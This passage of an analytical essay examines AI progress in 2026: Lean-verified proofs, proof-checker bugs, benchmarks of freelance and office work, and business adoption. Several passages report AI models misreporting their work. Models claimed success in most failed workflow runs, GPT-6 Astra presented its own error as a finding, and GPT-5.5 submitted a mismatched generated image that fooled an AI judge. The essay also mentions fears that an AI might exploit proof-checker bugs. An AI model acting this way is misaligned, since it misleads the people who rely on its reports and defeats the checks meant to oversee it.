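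Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. If the rows of the grid are (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n-by-n grid, each is a sum of n! products, and only the signs differ. When n is 20, that is about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The theorem states that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

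2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power of n, such as n^100, equals 2^(100 log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows 100 log n, however small c is, no fixed power of n is enough.

### How a computer checks a proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. In Lean, the statement of a theorem plays the role of a data type, and a proof is a program that produces something of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking a proof works roughly like this:

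1. A person or an AI writes the theorem's statement in Lean.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof, also as code.
3. Lean translates the code into elementary logical steps.
4. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from Lean's rules. If a single step fails, it rejects the proof.

The kernel could itself contain a mistake. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that powerful AI models led to a spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one try without being asked. His remedy was a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

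The Riemann proof was a severe test because it ran to 17 million lines. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent checkers, including Breitner's, had accepted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Five days after the first release, Anthropic researchers and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. People are still working out why the proof works. A draft explanation by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, linked from his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

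A proof checker doesn't verify that someone has written down the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If a programmer declares a, b and c only as "natural numbers" in Lean, the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false statement but reject any proof of it. A more common problem is that the code covers only part of a paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The Riemann proof avoided both problems because experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two separate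 tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

### Proofs as programs

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Writing a proof in Lean is a kind of programming, so a coding agent can write part of a proof, try to compile it, read the error message and try again, as it would with any other program.

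Checking each step helps a lot with long arguments. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If nobody checks the steps, the proof has a 37% chance of being correct. If a checker catches each mistake at once and the AI can retry, the AI completes a correct proof after attempting about 1,001 steps, including retries.

In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, describes how he and a colleague tried to guess which part of mathematics AI would master first. They expected it to be good at coding before it was good at proving theorems, so they learned some Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In February 2026, getting a language model to translate a research paper into Lean was still hard, and the code was poor. Within a month they had translated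 two of their own papers, and by November more than a dozen people in their field had done the same. Claude later wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic. The proof was a translation of known mathematics, but it was 13 million lines long and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Human volunteers had started the same job in 2024 and expected it to take years.

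Mathematics is therefore the clearest case of programming skill being useful outside software. It is less clear how much of AI's skill at discovering proofs came from practice at coding. Hu and colleagues found that training small models only on code improves their mathematics, but developers also train leading models on mathematics directly. Proof checkers score the models' proofs automatically during that training, much as unit tests score code. AI also doesn't need Lean to do original mathematics, since people checked the unit distance proof by reading it.

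Whatever the cause of the lag, the unit distance result came only eight months after OpenAI's system beat every human team at the university programming contest.

Checking a result takes longer when nobody can run it and nobody has written it in Lean. In the same project as the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires too many encrypted messages for anyone to carry it out. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see it recover a key in a few hours. The cryptographer Matthew Green concludes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that verification is now the bottleneck.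 He finds that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing ones that only look real.

### Known tools and new ideas

Green also thought the HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and only applied well-known tools more thoroughly than before. Bubeck thought the same of the unit distance result. Their views suggest that AI might stop making progress on problems that need a really new idea.

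Fortnow expects the P versus NP problem to be one of these. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that settling it will require new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he admits that his last forecast was badly wrong. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs, and he didn't imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

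The line between using old tools and inventing new ones is also blurry. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP uses a variant of an existing theory to split the problem into two cases, then handles one of them with diagonalization, a technique that Fortnow surveyed in 2000. Yet *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Tom Gur, a Cambridge computer scientist, described the advance as going far beyond mathematicians' previous methods. Both descriptions can be true, because much of good research consists of combining known methods in new ways. Most engineers don't need a fundamentally new idea either. An AI limited to known tools could therefore still be very good at technology research.

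In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt found that AI was poor at choosing good ideas in a research task, even though a computer could easily check the results. The mathematical results that autumn came from stronger models and suggest that this weakness was shrinking, at least where AI can make many attempts. But Fortnow notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so the company must have tried more than 3,700 to solve 372. Such a low success rate matters less in mathematics, where any solved problem is welcome, than in engineering, where a company that needs a battery to hold twice the charge can't use a solution to a different problem.

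### Theorems and useful technology

Few of these results are technologies. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI found a way in October to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, and proved in November that this exponent was the best possible. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. For n = 1,000, the formulas give a billion steps for the schoolbook method and roughly 5.6 million for the new one. But they leave out a constant multiplier, which in some methods, called "galactic", is so large that the method would save time only on problems far bigger than any real computer will face.

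Another of OpenAI's October results has the same limitation. The result overturned a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Engineers routinely solve such problems with existing software, and Fortnow predicts that the new method will never outperform it. Mathematical records are therefore a poor measure of how much useful technology AI is producing.

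The HAWK attack has more practical value, because it exposed a weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. Proof checking may be more valuable still. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), Adam Langley recalls a team that proved a small operating system correct and spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the software. If language models can take over that work, engineers could prove many more programs correct. This benefit would come directly from better programming and mathematics, without the need for a laboratory.

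### When an experiment sets the pace

In medicine, even an excellent drug design has to go through clinical trials. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received a dose in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

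If AI became a hundred times better at designing drugs next month, those patients' lungs would not respond any faster. Amdahl's law therefore applies here as it does to AI research, but the part that can't go faster is often much larger. If experiments take a share e of a project's time and AI makes the rest k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e) / k)

If experiments take 80% of a research project's time and thinking becomes instant, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A ten-year project would still take eight years.

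*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that experiments will slow progress but disputes that they will slow it this much. It argues mainly that if research labour were abundant and experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing every result. Companies would also have a strong reason to run more experiments at once.

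A ten-year project might consist of two years of thinking and 16 six-month experiments run one after another. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would take eight years. If AI also found that half of the experiments were unnecessary, it would take four years. If the company then ran the remaining eight in two batches of four, it would take one year.

| Change | Experiments | Total time | Speed-up |
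|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16, one at a time | 10 years | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 16, one at a time | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Better choice of experiments as well | 8, one at a time | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Running them in parallel as well | 8, four at a time | 1 year | 10 |

Most of the gain comes from the last two changes, which the simple version of Amdahl's law leaves out. But the last change requires four times as much laboratory space and equipment, and it works only if the experiments in a batch don't depend on each other's results. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before it, the project still takes four years. No plan can take less than six months, because at least one experiment has to finish.

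Forethought also points out that old data or simulations can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a specialised AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Working these out by experiment would arguably have taken millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold learned to predict them from structures that laboratories had already measured. Nobody has comparable records of how patients respond to drugs that don't exist yet, so the same approach would help much less in a Phase 3 trial.

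The paper concludes that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In its simple model, this requires total research effort to grow roughly a thousandfold over that decade. The paper raises this to ten thousandfold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. Even its conservative projection for AI research effort far exceeds that, growing fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

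The paper assumes the extra factor of ten without deriving it, which is the weak point in its argument. It supposes that more thinking can always make up for time spent waiting. In the invented project, more thinking helps a great deal while there are still experiments to cut or combine. After that, even another thousandfold increase in research effort doesn't help. The forecast is easier to defend as an average across fields. Forethought notes that a century's worth of progress could come mainly from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, while drug development and particle physics go more slowly. That would still be a huge change, but some technologies would lag far behind programming.

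Human experts have to wait for the same trials, so the wait doesn't by itself mean that AI is worse than they are at technology research. An AI could design better drugs than any chemist and still need four years of trials to prove they were better. But an AI that had to wait for trial results during training would learn drug design very slowly, unless quicker laboratory tests or records of old trials could replace most of the testing on patients.

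## Economic work

Most paid work can be judged much sooner than a new drug can. A client can look at a logo, a floor plan or a spreadsheet and accept or reject it. Researchers can therefore test AI on jobs that people have already been paid to do and ask whether the client would have accepted the result. These tests measure skill, while surveys of how many businesses use AI measure adoption, which depends on much besides skill. In 2026, skill and adoption changed at very different rates.

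### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index takes its jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The non-profit Center for AI Safety built the index with Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that sells training data. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out physical work, jobs that involve dealing with the client directly, and jobs whose results take a long time to judge.

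Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it meets the brief at least as well and would be acceptable to a reasonable client. The score is the share of projects that pass.

| When | Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
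| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the November scores, which come from comparisons that Anthropic published. With about 240 projects, each of the higher scores has a margin of error of five or six points, so chance can't explain the rise. The rise can't continue at the same rate for long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

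Better tools explain part of the rise. At launch, each agent could spend $30 per project. By July, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. A second AI also played a demanding client and sent poor work back for revision.

The July set-up gives programming skill an unusually large role. The models worked inside Claude Code and Codex, the agents that programmers use, with an added ability to click and type in ordinary desktop programs. One of these programs, OpenSCAD, builds 3D objects from written scripts, so a model can design a bracket by coding it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models using code to do what a designer would do by hand. But the first agents to pass any projects did best at audio, images, report writing and data retrieval, and they had ready-made tools for generating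 pictures and speech. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Any of the three could have raised the latest score. Better vision, for example, can help a model notice mistakes in its own floor plan.

In the July tests, AI models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or play-test a game in real time. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do other kinds of work.

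The grading also exposed a problem for anyone who wants to train models on such jobs. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched the human one. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are weak at using 3D software. A developer who used this judge as a reward would often reward work that clients would reject. But the judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still help a developer choose between two training methods.

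### The same model at 71% and 2.5%

Models do much better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy, and professionals in each judged whether a model's work was as good as a human expert's. Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context* reports that GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons, GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025.

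GPT-5.2 passed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. This test and GDPval both measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the difference in results must come mostly from the jobs. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the prompt supplies the necessary background. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need a video, a soundtrack and a 3D model that are consistent with each other. In Scale Labs' analysis of early failures, 36% of failed projects were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, for example showing a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The lag between programming and economic work can therefore look very small or very large, depending on which jobs a test includes.

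SemiAnalysis objects to choosing which jobs to test by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Its own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, materials science and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the test came out on November 1. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Even so, models that are superb at programming evidently still fail most very hard professional tasks.

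### Doing Epoch's work

Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model was given about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

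The best-performing models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. This doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing one, since the requirements they missed may be the hard ones. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the same result with newer models. None of the six models met the standard, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

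The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow.

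Epoch AI had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### The best programmer isn't always the best worker

Among the top models, the best programmers don't clearly do best at other paid work, though they should if programming skill carried over strongly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra 164, yet the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx even though Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, another strong coding model from the same company.

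These comparisons are weak evidence against transfer, because all of these models are excellent programmers and the differences between them are small. Over a longer period, models have clearly improved at programming and other paid work together. The comparisons do show that a lead in programming isn't enough to predict a lead in other work, as one would expect if developers also train models separately for office work, design and finance.

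The lag between AI's progress in programming and in other work is hard to measure because no test compares AI with programmers and with other workers in the same way. Fourteen months after AI beat every human team at the university programming contest, the best model still failed 59% of the freelance projects. The lag could be much shorter if it were measured from when AI can do a programmer's whole job instead of from the contest win.

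Physical work is further behind and harder to assess. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of controlling two robot arms, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, in tests that Anthropic ran itself. But simulated arms don't wear out or damage customers' property, so the score is weak evidence of how soon robots will do paid work.

### How many businesses use AI

A quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). AI use at work is rising only gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

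Revenue has grown much faster. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Revenue can grow quickly even when few new customers arrive, because existing customers can spend far more. McKinsey's percentage could also stay at 37% while the effect on profit at those companies grew tenfold.

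None of these figures measures what AI can do. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts emails with AI or has automated its accounts with it. Surveys also lag behind new models. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so the ability it showed on freelance projects had little time to have any effect before Fortune published the Census figures.

A more basic reason is that useful skill doesn't pay until it passes a threshold. Suppose a job takes a worker h hours, checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is acceptable with probability p. If the worker has to start again after a failure, the expected time is

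c + (1 − p)h

If a job takes a person ten hours to do and two hours to check, and the person redoes it whenever the model fails, using a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time takes 10.4 hours on average, which is slower than working without AI. At a 41.3% success rate the average is 7.9 hours, and at 90% it is three. A sensible firm would ignore the first model and might build its business around the third, so adoption could stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise very fast.

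Checking is also hard to skip, because models that fail a task often report that they succeeded. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers office workflows that run across several programs, and a model passes only if everything ends up as it should. In one analysis of failed runs, GPT-5.4 had reported success in 84% of its failures, a Claude Opus model in 72% and a Gemini model in 91%.

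Computing costs can also delay adoption, because AI can be able to do a job for some time before it is worth paying for. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every freelance project, each acceptable piece of work would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, compared with the $200 the median freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate, it would cost about $360. The true costs are lower because many attempts stop before reaching the limit.

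Changes in demand for human workers are just as hard to interpret. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. A client who makes a rough version with AI may then hire a person for a more ambitious job, so hiring could rise even if AI has become much more skilled.

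### When weak adoption is evidence

Adoption is better evidence of AI's skill when the buyer is willing and the usual obstacles are missing. Epoch AI's staff know the models well, gave each one the access it needed, and already use AI for basic charts, so when they reject the rest of the models' work, the most likely reason is a lack of skill. If a hospital has never tried AI because of its insurance contract, that isn't evidence about AI's skill.

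Low adoption could also cause AI's skills to lag. If Reed is right that models learn most jobs only by doing them, then each profession that keeps AI out also withholds the records that would make AI better at that profession's work. Computing firms, which use AI most, would supply the most practice, so programming would pull further ahead and the lag in other professions would reinforce itself.

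The freelance results count against a strong version of this idea. Between July and November, the best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% across projects as varied as jewellery design and animation, while business use of AI rose only gradually. The models can't have needed a large share of architects and animators to adopt them first. Developers may have bought practice data, made their own or got enough from a few heavy users, or the models may have become more capable in general. But the index leaves out work with clients and work that takes years to judge, where records from real deployment would matter most.

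### Whether ordinary jobs come before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research and development contributes less to the economy than people suppose. They also argue that fully automating it takes such a broad set of abilities that AI will be able to do most ordinary jobs first. They therefore disagree with the view that AI will master research and then spread to everything else.

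The first claim rests mostly on arithmetic. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research by private firms accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public research together accounted for about 0.4, or roughly a fifth. Most of the rest came from more equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour yields about 0.6% more output, an elasticity of 0.6. They think the elasticity for research is about five times smaller, or 0.12. If these elasticities held for large changes, ten times as much labour would multiply output by about four (10^0.6), and ten times as much research would multiply it by about 1.3 (10^0.12).

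One of the two later stressed that technological progress is still important. Ordinary labour, tools and infrastructure also produce it, by making experiments possible and getting inventions into use.

For the second claim, they reviewed 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six needed nothing beyond reasoning, writing, coding or mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks was in that group. The others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all that, it will already have automated a large part of ordinary work.

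They also doubt that automated AI research would speed up very much by itself, because it needs experiments as well as ideas. How far it could speed up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually holds everything back. In a standard model where ideas and experiments start out equally important, unlimited ideas with a fixed supply of chips could speed up research by at most

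2^(σ / (1 − σ))

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in US manufacturing, which would give a limit of about five. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their historical rate, but that is well within the limit, so it doesn't test the argument.

People who expect AI to automate research first can accept much of this. The arithmetic is about where the money will come from, and an AI could master research in 2027 and still earn most of its income from accounting in 2035. AI researchers are also not much like medical scientists, because their experiments are computer programs and involve no toxic materials. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that companies also have a strong incentive to automate AI research early. Erdil and Barnett think this incentive is weak, because most of the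 benefit of research goes to people other than those who paid for it. That is true of research in general, but an AI company sells the better model that its research produces.

Events so far in 2026 have gone somewhat against the order Erdil and Barnett predicted. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development, while three quarters of US businesses weren't using AI. But Erdil and Barnett's claim is about fully automating research, which nobody has done. Their advice that developers would earn more from ordinary office work than from narrow scientific reasoning looks better now that office tasks are a major growth area for training environments.

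If they are right about the abilities that research needs, an AI could not complete the loop without acquiring most paid skills along the way. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment is a small piece of evidence for this. The model could write the code, but it mistook its own error for a discovery, and that lapse of judgement would matter as much in an audit or an insurance claim as in AI research. Training that fixed the problem only in AI experiments would leave it in place in audits, so the length of the lag depends on how well the fix generalises.
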